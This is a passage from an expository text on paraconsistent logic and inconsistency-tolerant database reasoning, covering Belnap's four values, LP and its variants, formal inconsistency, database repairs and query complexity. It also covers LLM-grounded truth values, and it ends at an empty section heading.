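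"Or" errs in the other direction. "Employee 12 is active or on leave" is plainly *true*, although its only support is the payroll entry that the security desk disputes. A search for all staff who are active or on leave will therefore list Employee 12 with no sign of the dispute. A program that uses these tables should show the truth value of each part along with the answer.

Four values are also too few when one such computer reports to another. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Truth Values*, one computer tells a server that a sentence is true only, while a second tells it that the sentence is both true and false, so the server has conflicting accounts of what was reported. Yaroslav Shramko and Heinrich Wansing proposed sixteen values, one for each subset of Belnap's four. The extra values record the reports in more detail but don't change which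 inferences with "and", "or" and "not" are valid.

### Why explosion and disjunctive syllogism fail together

An inference is valid in Belnap's logic when no assignment of values makes every premise at least told true (*true* or *both*) while making the conclusion *false* or *neither*. Belnap instead required that the conclusion never rank below the premise in an order with *false* at the bottom, *true* at the top, and the other two values side by side in the middle. The two definitions agree for sentences built from these three connectives.

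To find a counterexample to explosion, give A the value *both* and B the value *false*. Then ¬A is also *both*. The premises A and ¬A are at least told true, but B is not. The same assignment shows where the four-line argument breaks:

1. A has the value *both*, so it passes.
2. ¬A has the value *both*, so it passes.
3. A ∨ B combines *both* with *false* and has the value *both*, so it passes.
4. B has the value *false*, so it fails.

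The derivation fails at the step from lines 2 and 3 to line 4, which uses disjunctive syllogism. Disjunction introduction, which leads from line 1 to line 3, holds on every assignment. If B has the value *true* instead, ¬B is *false*, so a contradiction does not entail every negated sentence either.

Familiar steps that remain valid include splitting "A and B" into A and B, joining them again, cancelling double negations, and exchanging "and" with "or" when moving a negation across them. Excluded middle is no longer valid, since "Employee 12 is on leave or not on leave" has the value *neither*. No sentence is valid without premises, because if every simple sentence has the value *neither*, the tables give every compound that value too.

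Disjunctive syllogism and modus ponens for the classical conditional both fail in first degree entailment (FDE), and the logic has no other conditional. *Belnap's First Degree Entailment (FDE) Logic*, a page from the TPTP library of test problems for theorem provers, comments "Not very useful!" where it lists the missing conditional among the logic's features.

### Priest's three values

Even if nobody has reported whether Employee 12 is on leave, we may want to say that the employee either is or isn't. We can do so if we drop the value *neither*. Florencio Asenjo proposed using many-valued logic in this way in his doctoral dissertation, and in 1979 Graham Priest published the three-valued system now known as LP, the Logic of Paradox. LP uses Belnap's tables without the rows and columns for *neither*, and defines valid inference the same way.

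Every sentence in LP is true, false or *both*, so excluded middle is valid again, as is every other sentence that classical logic proves without premises. Even ¬(A ∧ ¬A) is valid, because it is *both* when A is *both*, and LP counts *both* as true when testing validity. LP therefore has the same logical truths as classical logic but differs on what follows from premises. Explosion and disjunctive syllogism still fail, under the same assignment as before.

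Priest is a dialetheist and reads *both* literally, holding that sentences such as the liar are both true and false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the values can also express what someone is committed to believing, so people who think no contradiction is true can also use LP.

*Interpolation in Non-Classical Logics* (2025) notes that the conditional sometimes used with LP supports neither modus ponens nor modus tollens, the step from "if A then B" and "not B" to "not A". This conditional is again "not A, or B". Modus tollens fails when A is *true* and B is *both*, because the conditional and "not B" are then at least true, but "not A" is *false*.

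One remedy is to add a new conditional. *A survey of paraconsistent logics* (2011) describes an extension of LP in which "if A then B" is true when A is not true at all or B is at least true. Modus ponens then always holds, because if the conditional is true and A is at least true, B must be at least true. Adding one axiom, which amounts to explosion, would turn this logic into classical logic.

The new conditional lets the personnel office draw conclusions from its rules, but it also lets contradictions spread. Suppose the rules are "if Employee 12 is active, the badge opens the door" and "if Employee 12 is not active, the badge does not open the door". Both antecedents are at least true, so the office must now conclude that the badge does and does not open the door. Nothing follows about salaries, but the conflict has spread from the employee's status to the door, and more rules would spread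 it further. The old conditional avoids this only because it yields no conclusion from either rule.

### Recovering inferences where the data are clean

The worse problem is that LP loses conclusions even about Employee 7, whose record nobody disputes. From "Employee 7 is active" and "Employee 7 is not active, or badge 7 opens the door", LP does not yield "badge 7 opens the door". The inference fails because the definition of validity considers every assignment that makes the premises at least true, and one of these gives "Employee 7 is active" the value *both*. Qiao and Roos (2014) note more generally, in *An argumentation system for reasoning with conflict-minimal paraconsistent ALC*, that LP draws fewer conclusions than classical logic even from consistent information.

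In 1991 Priest proposed minimally inconsistent LP, which ignores assignments with more contradictions than the premises require. *Sequent-Type Calculi for Systems of Nonmonotonic Paraconsistent Logics* (2020) gives an exact definition. A model of a theory is an assignment that gives every premise the value *true* or *both*. A model is minimally inconsistent if no other model of the theory gives the value *both* to a proper subset of the simple sentences that have it in this one. A conclusion follows if it is *true* or *both* in every minimally inconsistent model.

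Take five premises:

1. Employee 12 is active.
2. Employee 12 is not active.
3. Employee 12 is not active, or badge 12 opens the door.
4. Employee 7 is active.
5. Employee 7 is not active, or badge 7 opens the door.

Premises 1 and 2 force "Employee 12 is active" to have the value *both* in every model. In a minimally inconsistent model nothing else is *both*, because nothing else has to be. "Employee 7 is active" must then be plainly *true*, which makes the first half of premise 5 plainly *false*, so badge 7 has to open the door and LP recovers the inference. LP does not recover the corresponding inference for Employee 12, because the disputed entry already makes premise 3 at least true whether or not badge 12 works. The salary of nine million euros does not follow either, since a minimally inconsistent model can make that sentence *false*.

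This is the minimum a personnel office could reasonably ask for, and nobody had to identify the consistent records by hand. If the whole database is consistent, some model has no contradictions, and the conclusions are exactly the classical ones.

The drawback is that new information can cancel old conclusions. If the security desk reports tomorrow that Employee 7 is not active, "badge 7 opens the door" no longer follows, although all its premises remain. Logicians call such reasoning non-monotonic. Qiao and Roos handle it by recording which assumptions of consistency each conclusion needs. They treat a conclusion and its assumptions as an argument that other arguments may defeat, and accept the conclusion if every stable set of arguments supports it.

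The method also becomes cautious when the data do not show where a conflict lies. The Stanford article has an example that we can restate for Employee 9, using "if A then B" for "not A, or B":

1. Employee 9 is active.
2. If Employee 9 is active, Employee 9 has a badge.
3. If Employee 9 has a badge, the register lists it.
4. The register does not list it.

The article uses the example to explain adaptive logics, which Diderik Batens and colleagues in Ghent developed. In an adaptive logic, a reasoner applies disjunctive syllogism on the assumption that the sentence involved is not contradictory, and withdraws the step if that assumption fails. Here the reasoner first derives that Employee 9 has a badge, and then that the register lists it. The reasoner finds that this contradicts line 4 and withdraws the last step.

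Minimally inconsistent LP also withdraws the conclusion that Employee 9 has a badge. A single contradiction is enough to satisfy all four premises, but it can be in any of three places. If it concerns whether Employee 9 is active, Employee 9 need not have a badge, so the conclusion fails in one of the minimally inconsistent models even though no report directly contradicts it. In a longer chain, every intermediate conclusion fails in the same way. Recovery works best when two reports directly contradict each other, and much less well for contradictions like the one in the SUMO ontology that took 120 steps to prove.

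### Marking a sentence as consistent

Newton da Costa's approach expresses the assumption of consistency in the language itself. He began the family of systems that Walter Carnielli, Marcelo Coniglio and others developed as the logics of formal inconsistency. These logics have an operator ∘, where ∘A means that A is consistent. The Stanford article defines the family by two conditions: explosion must fail for some sentences, so that A and ¬A do not always yield B, but ∘A, A and ¬A together must always do so.

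In these logics, an unmarked contradiction does no general damage, while a contradiction in a marked sentence is as destructive as in classical logic. The mark restores disjunctive syllogism:

1. ∘A. (A is marked as consistent.)
2. ¬A. (Premise.)
3. A ∨ B. (Premise.)
4. If A is the half that holds, then lines 1 and 2 yield B by the restricted form of explosion.
5. If B is the half that holds, then B holds already.
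6. B holds in either case.

If the office marks "Employee 7 is active", the same reasoning shows that badge 7 opens the door. Whatever follows classically from some premises also follows from them here once the right sentences are marked. In da Costa's best-known system, C₁, the axioms imply that a sentence is marked if its parts are, so it is enough to mark simple sentences.

C₁ needs no new symbol for consistency, because ∘A abbreviates ¬(A ∧ ¬A). This explains why da Costa required that the law of non-contradiction not be valid, a condition that otherwise looks arbitrary. If the law were valid, every sentence would count as consistent, and explosion would hold for every sentence.

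The weakness of this approach is that contradicting a sentence marked as consistent makes the whole theory trivial. If payroll had marked "Employee 12 is active" as consistent in February, the security desk's entry in March would have had this effect. Minimally inconsistent LP would have withdrawn only the conclusions that depended on the disputed sentence. A mark is safe when there is an independent reason for it, for instance when only one department can write to a field and the software rejects a second value. Records that several departments write to lack this safeguard.

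### Relevant logic

The logics described so far block explosion because its premises contain a contradiction. Relevant logic requires a connection between premises and conclusion, so it also rules out some inferences that involve no contradiction, such as the one from B to "if A then B" for an arbitrary A. In the standard systems, "if A then B" can be a logical truth only if A and B share at least one simple sentence. "If Employee 12 is active and not active, then Employee 7 earns nine million euros" is not a logical truth in these systems because its two parts share no simple sentence.

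Their conditional is a separate connective, so disjunctive syllogism can fail while modus ponens holds. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it also supports modus tollens, unlike the conditionals discussed for LP. Its meaning is harder to state, because no truth table defines it. In the usual account, "if A then B" holds at a point when, for every pair of points related to that point, B holds at the second if A holds at the first. This account needs more explanation than a record of who reported what, which counts against it under Jaśkowski's requirement of an intuitive justification.

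Belnap's four-valued logic is relevant logic without the conditional. According to *Relevance Logic in Computer Science*, researchers in artificial intelligence have used either the four values or the proof rules for the conditional. Stuart Shapiro and Mitchell Wand recommended the proof rules in 1976 for question-answering systems. They thought an implication in such a system should also work as a useful rule of inference, an instruction for getting from one stored fact to another.

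### What the loss of disjunctive syllogism costs

People use disjunctive syllogism to reason by elimination. For example, someone who looks for a badge in the drawer and does not find it concludes that the employee still has it. Belnap's logic and LP, taken alone, never allow this step, so they fail Jaśkowski's second requirement, that a logic be rich enough for practical inference. They cannot apply the badge rule to Employee 7 even when the data contain no contradictions.

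The Internet Encyclopedia compares classical logic with Newtonian physics, which breaks down at extreme scales but works for ordinary purposes. On this view, detectives and sudoku solvers can keep using disjunctive syllogism because their subject matter is consistent. This fairly describes what paraconsistent logicians do, but it does not help when nobody knows which records are consistent.

Beall would keep logic weak and have each theory add its own rules. A theory of knowledge, for example, must include the step from "Agnes knows that Max is sleeping" to "Max is sleeping", which no logic provides. Disjunctive syllogism for employment records could be another such rule. A weak logic therefore need not lead to a weak theory, but Beall admits that the weaker the logic is, the harder theorists have to work to build these rules. For employment records, the personnel office would have to do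 that work.

Minimally inconsistent LP and the adaptive logics automatically allow reasoning by elimination where contradictions don't interfere, which makes them the best answer to the objection that LP blocks such reasoning. Where the conflicts are plain disagreements between reports, these logics return every conclusion that a clerk would draw from the uncontradicted records. Long arguments are still difficult, because whether a step by elimination is allowed depends on the whole database, and a contradiction anywhere in the chain behind the step may cancel it. A reasoner who stores a result and builds on it later has to check that it still holds. The Stanford article points out that for some of these logics, no procedure is guaranteed to confirm a valid inference after finitely many steps.

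So Feferman's doubt about sustained reasoning still applies, but more narrowly. An argument of any length can be carried out in these logics, but its conclusion comes with a condition. That condition is appropriate when a database contains hidden contradictions. A classical reasoner reaches the same conclusion without the condition, but has no better grounds for it. Quasi-classical logic instead keeps disjunctive syllogism and restricts what a reasoner may do after disjunction introduction.

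### Language models as sources of verdicts

Belnap's computer receives its reports from people. *Sound and Complete Neurosymbolic Reasoning with LLM-Grounded Interpretations* (Allen, Chhikara and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model instead. When the reasoning program needs the value of a simple sentence, it sends the model two separate requests, one to verify the sentence and one to refute it. The program repeats each request, takes the majority answer, and stores the resulting pair so that the value cannot change during a proof.

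If a model verifies a claim and cannot refute it, the claim gets Belnap's value *true*. If the model both verifies and refutes the claim, the value is *both*. One model could neither verify nor refute the claim that America was discovered in 1492, since people disagree about who discovered it. The requests to verify and to refute each have a third possible answer, for replies that follow neither format, which makes nine possible pairs. This third answer never occurred in the experiments, so the results use only Belnap's four values.

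The logic used with these values is Richard Angell's logic of analytic containment, which is stricter than Belnap's. A conclusion may not introduce subject matter that the premises lack, so "A or B" does not follow from A. Allen and colleagues prove that its proof system remains sound (it proves only valid inferences) and complete (it proves all of them) when a language model supplies the values. They acknowledge that the theorem is modest, since it would hold for any fixed table of values and does not show that the model's verdicts are true.

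To measure the quality of the verdicts, the team took 400 question-and-answer pairs each from GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, and SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual ones. Half the answers in each set were correct. Six models judged them, three large (Llama 4 Maverick, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and three smaller versions from the same companies. The models also gave ordinary true-or-false verdicts for comparison. Macro F1 is a score from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to performance on the true and false cases.

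| Benchmark and models | Macro F1, two requests | Share of cases decided | Macro F1, one request |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA, large | 0.699 | 59% | 0.633 |
| GPQA, small | 0.608 | 50% | 0.559 |
| SimpleQA, large | 0.736 | 58% | 0.657 |
| SimpleQA, small | 0.624 | 50% | 0.570 |

The two-request method scored about six points higher on average, counting only the cases it decided. It abstained whenever the value was *both* or *neither*, while the ordinary method had to answer every question. Part or perhaps all of the gain could therefore come from skipping hard cases. A fair test would let the ordinary method skip the same number of cases, such as those where the model was least confident, but the published comparison does not include such a test. The two-request method also took roughly two and a half to three times as long.

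About 30 percent of all verdicts were *both*, compared with 11 percent (large models) or 20 percent (small ones) that were *neither*. Allen and colleagues interpret *both* as a sign that a model's knowledge is contradictory. Some of the contradictions probably also come from the way the program asks, because a model that tends to go along with any request will verify a claim when asked to verify it and refute it when asked to refute it. Differences between model families suggest this second cause. In one analysis of SimpleQA, GPT models gave *both* for 59 percent of the claims and almost never gave *neither*, while Claude models gave *both* for about 20 percent and *neither* for 30 percent.

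*Neither True nor False* (2026) points to a related difficulty with *neither*. The study tested small language models on plural sentences that seem neither true nor false, such as "the doors are locked" when only some are. With a plain prompt, seven models answered "neither" to both the sentence and its negation in at most 15 percent of cases. Four of the seven called both false more than half the time. A database that took those two "false" answers as reports would count the "false" for the negation as a "true" for the sentence, and would store *both* where *neither* was right. Another prompt raised one model's rate of double "neither" answers from 1 to 56 percent, but lowered another's from 2 percent to zero. Asking about verification and refutation, as Allen and colleagues do, may avoid the confusion, though nobody has tested their prompts on such sentences.

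The team also tried the complete system on a small knowledge base about medicines. It contained 200 facts and 28 rules, some of them deliberately false, such as the rule that benzodiazepines are not addictive. The program derived 712 further statements and asked GPT-4o about each one. It found 92 conflicts between a derived statement and GPT-4o's answer, including one for each of the 25 opioids that a false rule had classified as non-addictive. None of the conflicts made the theory trivial. The run took under 13 minutes, nearly all of it spent waiting for GPT-4o.

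This shows that the parts work together, and that comparing derived statements with a model's verdicts can expose bad rules. It is little evidence of the logic's value, because an ordinary program could derive the same 712 statements, ask the same questions and list the same 92 disagreements, provided it drew no further conclusions from the disagreements. Allen and colleagues leave it to future work to settle the matter by giving a classical and a paraconsistent reasoner the same verdicts and counting how often the classical one breaks down.

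Other proposals change the set of values. *Breaking the Chains of Probability* (2026) has a language model give each statement separate numbers for truth, indeterminacy and falsity. It argues that Belnap's four values are too coarse to express degrees. Mitchell and Wang (2026), in *Agentic Interpretation*, stay closer to Belnap. Their language model examines claims about a computer program and separately grades the evidence for and against each claim as absent, weak or strong. As in Belnap's scheme, the grades can rise but never fall.

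In Mitchell and Wang's example, a payment program reads incoming data through an outside component whose source code the analyst cannot see. A general look at the documentation weakly supports the claim that the component is safe. The model then finds a gap in how the parts of the program fit together, searches again for one particular kind of weakness, and records strong evidence against the claim alongside the weak evidence for it. Mitchell and Wang invented the component and its security warnings, and they have not yet built the system.

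## Reasoning from the consistent parts of an inconsistent base

A reasoner can keep every classical rule, including explosion, by applying the rules only to consistent parts of the data. Logics with extra truth values, by contrast, give up some of these rules. Explosion does no harm under this restriction because no consistent part contains both a statement and its negation. Sgaravatti's principle that people have reason to believe whatever follows from a consistent part of their beliefs is a version of this strategy. But an inconsistent set of data has many consistent parts, and they support different conclusions.

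### Maximal consistent subsets and repairs

Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor gave the strategy its standard form in 1970. A maximal consistent subset of the premises is a consistent subset that would become inconsistent if one added any other premise. The premises A, ¬A and C have two such subsets, {A, C} and {¬A, C}. Some conclusions, such as C, follow from every maximal consistent subset, while others, such as A, follow from at least one but not all.

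The conclusions that follow from an inconsistent base depend on how people divide information into sentences. Suppose payroll enters "Employee 12 is active" and "Employee 12 works in Accounts" separately, and the security desk enters "Employee 12 is not active". Both maximal consistent subsets contain "Employee 12 works in Accounts". If payroll instead enters the single sentence "Employee 12 is active and works in Accounts", one of the two subsets contains only the security desk's entry, so it no longer follows from both subsets that Employee 12 works in Accounts. Database rows often record several facts at once, so a contradiction about one column can block conclusions about the rest of the row.

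Marcelo Arenas, Leopoldo Bertossi and Jan Chomicki brought the idea to databases in 1999. A repair is a consistent database that differs as little as possible from the original (Hannula 2026, *Getting to the Root*). A repair may have to add facts when a constraint requires them. The constraints below only exclude combinations of facts, so every repair is a maximal consistent subset of the stored facts. The original database keeps all its entries, and repairs only define which answers a program should accept.

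Rescher and Manor's subsets can leave out any premise, whereas a repair can drop facts but must satisfy all the constraints. Using repairs therefore assumes that the constraints are correct, or at least that the office trusts them more than its entries.

### Five facts, two constraints and four repairs

Suppose the personnel database contains these facts:

1. Employee 12 is active.
2. Employee 12 has left.
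3. Employee 7 is active.
4. Badge 31 belongs to Employee 12.
5. Badge 31 belongs to Employee 7.

It also has two constraints: nobody is both active and gone, and no badge belongs to two people. Facts 1 and 2 conflict, and so do facts 4 and 5. Fact 3 conflicts with nothing. Each repair keeps fact 3 and one fact from each conflicting pair, which gives four repairs: {1, 3, 4}, {1, 3, 5}, {2, 3, 4} and {2, 3, 5}.

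A program can answer a query in three ways. The AR policy accepts what holds in every repair. The IAR policy accepts what follows from the common core, meaning the facts that all repairs share, which here is fact 3 alone. The brave policy accepts what holds in at least one repair. In *Querying Inconsistent Prioritized Data with ORBITS*, Bienvenu and Bourgaux (2022) describe AR answers as plausible, IAR answers as most reliable and brave answers as possible.

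| Query | Every repair | Common core | At least one repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is Employee 7 active? | yes | yes | yes |
| Does badge 31 belong to anybody? | yes | no | yes |
| Does badge 31 belong to an active employee? | no | no | yes |
| Is Employee 12 active? | no | no | yes |
| Has Employee 12 left? | no | no | yes |

"No" in this table means only that the program does not accept the answer. The two cautious policies differ on badge 31. Every repair contains fact 4 or fact 5, so the badge has an owner in all of them, but the common core contains neither fact. The answer in the third row fails because of only one repair, {2, 3, 4}, in which the badge belongs to somebody who has left.

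The last two rows show that answers accepted in at least one repair can contradict each other. Fact 1 supports "Employee 12 is active". Fact 2, together with the first constraint, supports "Employee 12 is not active". The salary of nine million euros does not follow, because no single repair contains both facts. But a program that uses this policy must never draw conclusions from two accepted answers combined. Jaśkowski imposed the same restriction on statements by different speakers.

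Conclusions that hold in every repair are much better premises for further reasoning. If two sentences hold in every repair, so does anything that classical logic derives from them. Disjunctive syllogism, disjunction introduction and proof by contradiction all work on such conclusions, and a program can store one and use it in later proofs. The same is true of conclusions from the common core. This largely answers Feferman's doubt about sustained reasoning, as long as the data stay the same. A new entry can create a conflict and cancel an old conclusion, as in minimally inconsistent LP.

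With either cautious policy, however, the office learns very little about a disputed record. It learns only that Employee 12 is active or has left. To learn more, the office needs somebody to say which source is better.

### Preferring some facts to others

A preference between two conflicting facts reduces the number of repairs to consider. If the office trusts payroll over the security desk about who is employed, it can discard the two repairs that contain fact 2. "Employee 12 is active" and "Badge 31 belongs to an active employee" then hold in every remaining repair, though badge 31 still has two possible owners. *A Rule-Based Approach to Specifying Preferences over Conflicting Facts* (2025) describes a method in which people write general rules and a program derives such preferences from them.

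With longer chains of conflicts, it is less obvious which repairs are best. *Using ASP(Q) to Handle Inconsistent Prioritized Data* (Bienvenu, Bourgaux and colleagues, 2026) compares three definitions. Under the simplest, a repair is Pareto-optimal if one cannot improve it by adding a fact that is preferred to every fact removed to make room for it. Global optimality also rules out repairs that one could improve by adding several facts together, provided that each fact removed is worse than at least one of those added. A repair is completion-optimal if it is best under some way of settling all the preferences that the office left open.

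Bienvenu and colleagues also tested a cheaper method, the grounded repair. Suppose a third constraint says that nobody who has left owns a badge, and take three facts: Employee 12 is active, Employee 12 has left, and Badge 31 belongs to Employee 12. The office prefers the first fact to the second and the second to the third. The program proceeds as follows:

1. It accepts "Employee 12 is active", because nothing of equal or better standing conflicts with it.
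2. It rejects "Employee 12 has left", which conflicts with the accepted fact.
3. It accepts "Badge 31 belongs to Employee 12", because the only fact that conflicted with it has gone.

The program repeats these steps until nothing changes, and leaves out the statements in any conflict that the steps do not settle. The result may be smaller than the common core of the best repairs, but everything that follows from it also holds in every best repair.

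### How the difficulty grows with the data

Each independent conflict between two facts doubles the number of repairs. Three hundred such conflicts give more repairs than there are atoms in the observable universe, so no program can answer a query by listing all the repairs. Whether there is a faster method depends on the policy.

A fact belongs to every repair exactly when it is in no conflict, so the program can answer a query from the common core by removing every fact involved in a conflict and running the query on the rest. To find answers that hold in at least one repair, the program looks for a small consistent set of facts that produces the answer, since some repair must contain that set. Both methods take polynomial time under the usual database constraints and for DL-Lite, a family of simple ontology languages designed for querying large data. Polynomial time means that the running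 time grows no faster than some fixed power of the amount of data.

Deciding whether an answer holds in every repair is coNP-complete in general, so no polynomial-time method exists for it unless P = NP. To reject a candidate answer, a program must find a repair in which the answer does not hold. Checking a proposed repair is quick, but finding one can require a search through exponentially many repairs.

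The table gives the worst cases for DL-Lite ontologies and for databases with functional dependencies, which are constraints requiring the values in some columns to determine the values in others. The entries apply when the query and the constraints stay fixed while the data grow.

| Repairs that count | Every repair | Common core | At least one repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | coNP-complete | polynomial | polynomial |
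| Pareto- or completion-optimal | coNP-complete | coNP-complete | NP-complete |
| Globally optimal | Π₂ᵖ-complete | Π₂ᵖ-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |

NP-complete problems are as hard as coNP-complete ones, but the program searches for an example instead of a counterexample. The classes in the last row involve one search inside another, because the program must find a repair and then check that no better one exists. Preferences therefore make answers more informative but remove the shortcuts for the two easy policies.

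The difficulty also depends on the ontology language. *ABox Abduction for Inconsistent Knowledge Bases under Repair Semantics* (2026) gives the complexity of deciding whether an individual belongs to a class when both the ontology and the data can grow. Deciding whether this holds in at least one repair stays easy in two DL-Lite languages but is NP-complete in EL⊥, another lightweight language. Deciding whether it holds in every repair is coNP-complete in all three.

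### Easy and hard database queries

The coNP result describes the worst case, and many common database queries avoid it. For example, suppose one table lists each employee's manager and another lists each manager's deputy, but some employees have two recorded managers and some managers have two recorded deputies. A program can check whether some employee has a manager with a deputy, whichever entries are right. It first removes every employee with at least one recorded manager who has no deputy. If any employee remains, the answer is yes in every repair, because all of that employee's possible managers have deputies. If none remains, choosing a manager without a deputy for each employee gives a repair in which the answer is no.

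Hannula gives this procedure for chains of any length. It works backwards from the last table and reads each group of competing entries at most once. A direct translation of the same question into logic can take time that grows as nᵏ, for n entries and k tables.

In another query, one table gives the project that each manager runs, a second gives the project that each auditor checks, and both contain rival entries. The query is whether some project has both a manager and an auditor in every repair. To find a repair where none does, the program must assign each manager and each auditor to one of their recorded projects so that no project gets both. A choice that works for one manager may leave an auditor with no available project. Finding such a repair is a form of the satisfiability problem, the standard NP-complete problem, even though the query uses only two tables.

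*A Trichotomy in the Data Complexity of Certain Query Answering* (2015) shows how to tell such queries apart. It covers yes-or-no queries that join tables without using the same table twice, on databases whose only constraints are primary keys, the columns that should identify a row uniquely. A program can determine from a query's structure which of three cases applies. In the easiest case, an ordinary database query computes the answer directly from the inconsistent data. In the middle case, no such query exists, but a polynomial-time method does. In the hardest case, the problem is coNP-complete. Koutris and Wijsen proved in *Consistent Query Answering for Primary Keys in Logspace* (2018) that a query is never in the hardest case if all its joins match a reference in one table to the primary key of another. They call this undoubtedly the most common type of join. The query about deputies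 has this form, unlike the one about auditors.

These results treat the query as fixed. Hannula shows that if queries can grow without limit, the problem becomes Π₂ᵖ-complete, even for a class in which each query, taken alone, is in the easiest case. The problem is again solvable in polynomial time if each key has one column and a bounded number of the query's variables determine all the others through the keys, as the first variable does in the chain of managers and deputies. With two-column keys, that bound no longer helps. A large organisation can therefore expect to run a set of short, familiar queries on very large inconsistent databases, but it has less assurance about long queries that software generates.

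### What solvers achieve

*LinCQA* (Fan, Ouyang and colleagues, 2022) presents a system for a large class of easy queries. It rewrites a query so that an ordinary database program returns only the answers that hold in every repair, in time proportional to the size of the data. In a small example, the query is for employees who work in a city whose manager started in 2020. The plain query returns three employees, but only employee 0022 is an answer in every repair. The database lists 0022 in both New York and Chicago, whose managers both started in 2020. The other two employees may work in Boston, whose manager started in either 2020 or 2021.

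The largest test used 551 million rows from the programming site Stack Overflow, about 400 gigabytes. LinCQA finished all five queries and was the fastest system on each. This shows that the method scales, but it is weaker evidence of how well the method handles contradictions, because every possible answer was also certain on four of the queries, and 1,245 of 1,250 were on the fifth. Fan and colleagues also chose the keys for several tables themselves, so some of the "conflicts" may be ordinary records that happen to share a key. By contrast, in artificial data with conflicts in 10 percent of the rows, one query had 571,047 possible answers, of which only 311,573 held in every repair.

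For queries outside the easy class, most systems translate the search for a repair into a problem for a general-purpose solver, which is slower and less predictable. One system that competes with LinCQA and uses this approach ran for more than an hour on two queries from a standard business benchmark. LinCQA completed both.

Bienvenu and Bourgaux's system ORBITS also uses a solver. They tested it on a public dataset about American physicians with more than 8 million facts, 2 percent of which were involved in a conflict. Of one query's 1,739 possible answers, 1,655 followed from the common core, 7 more held in every repair, and 77 held in some repairs but not all. For this query, the common core gave almost all the answers that hold in every repair, and it takes much less computation than checking every repair.

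When Bienvenu and Bourgaux ranked the facts on a five-point scale, only 29 answers remained in dispute, and 23 no longer held in any of the best repairs. The ranks were random, so these numbers show how many disputed answers preferences can settle, but not whether they settle them correctly. With a two-point scale and the fastest method for each query, ORBITS took 0.1 to 3.4 seconds on each to find the answers that held in at least one of the best repairs. Another method exceeded the 30-minute limit on one of the same queries. These times exclude finding the conflicts and loading the data.

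Bienvenu and colleagues ran the newest tests in 2026, including the first implementation of globally optimal repairs. Most of their datasets were small, with 75,000 to 78,000 artificial facts, and the program had ten minutes and 8 gigabytes of memory for each task. In the most contradictory of these small datasets, 44 percent of the facts were in conflict and the test queries had 1,641 possible answers. Of these answers, 1,500 held in the grounded repair. For the other 141, the program could always determine whether an answer held in every Pareto-optimal repair, and 26 did. When it checked the same 141 against globally optimal repairs, it confirmed 9 and ran out of time on 82.

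The grounded repair took more computation on larger datasets. The program computed it in about two minutes for the dataset just described. On two million facts, it needed less than a minute when there were few conflicts but ran out of memory when there were more. Before computing the repair, the program also had to work out which facts could defeat which others, and this took up to an hour on the largest dataset. The amount of conflict therefore limits these systems at least as much as the amount of data.

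### Compiling axioms into database rules

All these solvers look for conflicts in the data. In *Inconsistency-Tolerant Reasoning with Classical Logic and Large Databases* (2009), Kao, Hinrichs and Genesereth describe a program that works mostly on the axioms instead. It accepts any conclusion that follows from the axioms together with some part of the database that is consistent with them. This is the "at least one repair" policy, which they call strict existential entailment.

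Their method turns the axioms into rules for a database program and adds a test to each rule, so that the rule never applies to facts that contradict one another. We can follow it in their own example by replacing the letters with staff. The axioms are:

- If anybody has not approved somebody's leave, everyone who reports to Anna gets a reminder.
- Anna approves the leave of everyone who reports to her.

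The database contains three facts. Anna has not approved Ben's leave, Ben reports to Anna, and Anna, who runs the department, reports to herself. The compilation has three steps:

1. From the first axiom, the program forms a rule: Z gets a reminder if Z reports to Anna and X has not approved Y's leave.
2. It checks when the conditions of this rule would violate the second axiom. That happens when X is Anna and Y is Z, because Anna approves the leave of anyone who reports to her.
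3. It adds a test that excludes this case.

Under the finished rule, Anna gets a reminder because "Anna reports to herself" and "Anna has not approved Ben's leave" are consistent with the axioms. Ben does not get one, because it would depend on "Ben reports to Anna" and "Anna has not approved Ben's leave", which together contradict the second axiom.

The program never lists the repairs or looks at the data during compilation, so an office can reuse the compiled rules as its records change, and an ordinary database system can run them. Kao and colleagues proved that these rules give exactly the conclusions that the definition allows. The theorem covers axioms that are general rules about a fixed list of named individuals, without function symbols, and excludes axioms that require some unnamed thing to exist. The compilation also has to finish, which happens only if repeated inference from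 the axioms eventually stops producing new ones.

The policy still lets the program accept opposite conclusions. In the same example, the program accepts both that Anna has not approved Ben's leave, which is in the database, and that she has, which follows from Ben's reporting to her. Kao and colleagues leave it to future work to show users which conclusions contradict each other. Without that, a user who sees one answer isn't warned that the opposite answer has equal support.

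### Splitting by context

Repairs divide a database mechanically, and a single repair may mix entries from several departments in a combination that nobody believes. People can also divide information by subject or point of view. Cyc, the common-sense knowledge base whose public version is OpenCyc, does this with microtheories. A microtheory is a collection of statements that share assumptions, and it can inherit statements from more general microtheories. Each microtheory is meant to be consistent, but different microtheories may contradict each other. For example, Dracula can be a vampire in a microtheory about Bram Stoker's novel even if there are no vampires in another about the real world.

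The personnel office could give payroll and the security desk a microtheory each. Employee 12 would then be active in one and gone in the other, and classical reasoning would be safe in both. But some questions, such as which active employees can open the front door, can only be answered with facts from both departments. If a new microtheory inherits everything from the other two, it inherits the contradiction as well.

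"Chunk and permeate" handles this by letting only selected results cross from one part to another. Bryson Brown and Graham Priest introduced it in *Chunk and permeate, a paraconsistent inference strategy. Part I* (2004) and used it to model the early calculus. Mathematicians of the seventeenth century found the slope of a curve by treating a tiny quantity h first as different from zero and later as zero. For the curve x², the reasoning has two chunks:

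1. In the first chunk, h is not zero, so one may divide by it. The slope is ((x + h)² − x²) / h, which simplifies to 2x + h.
2. Only the equation "slope = 2x + h" passes into the second chunk.
3. In the second chunk, h is zero, so the slope is 2x.

Each chunk is consistent, and the answer is correct. If the statement "h is not zero" also passed into the second chunk, that chunk would contain a contradiction, and every statement would follow from it in classical logic. The method therefore depends on choosing which statements may pass between chunks. Brown and Priest prove results about when the chunks stay consistent.

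Brown and Priest later applied the strategy to early quantum theory. On this account, physicists who used Bohr's model kept classical logic and controlled which results they carried from one set of assumptions to another. Mortensen, Priest and Benham applied it to Dirac's delta function, which physicists treat as zero everywhere except at one point but still enclosing an area of one. No ordinary function has both properties. A rigorous replacement came 30 years later and was considerably more complicated, so reasoning in separate chunks can be practical even where a consistent theory exists.

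For the personnel office, a chunk that answers questions about doors could take employment status from payroll and badge ownership from the security desk. Its answers would be consistent, but only because someone had decided which department to trust for each kind of fact. The person who sets up the chunks for the calculus must also know beforehand where the contradiction is.

### Hewitt's objection

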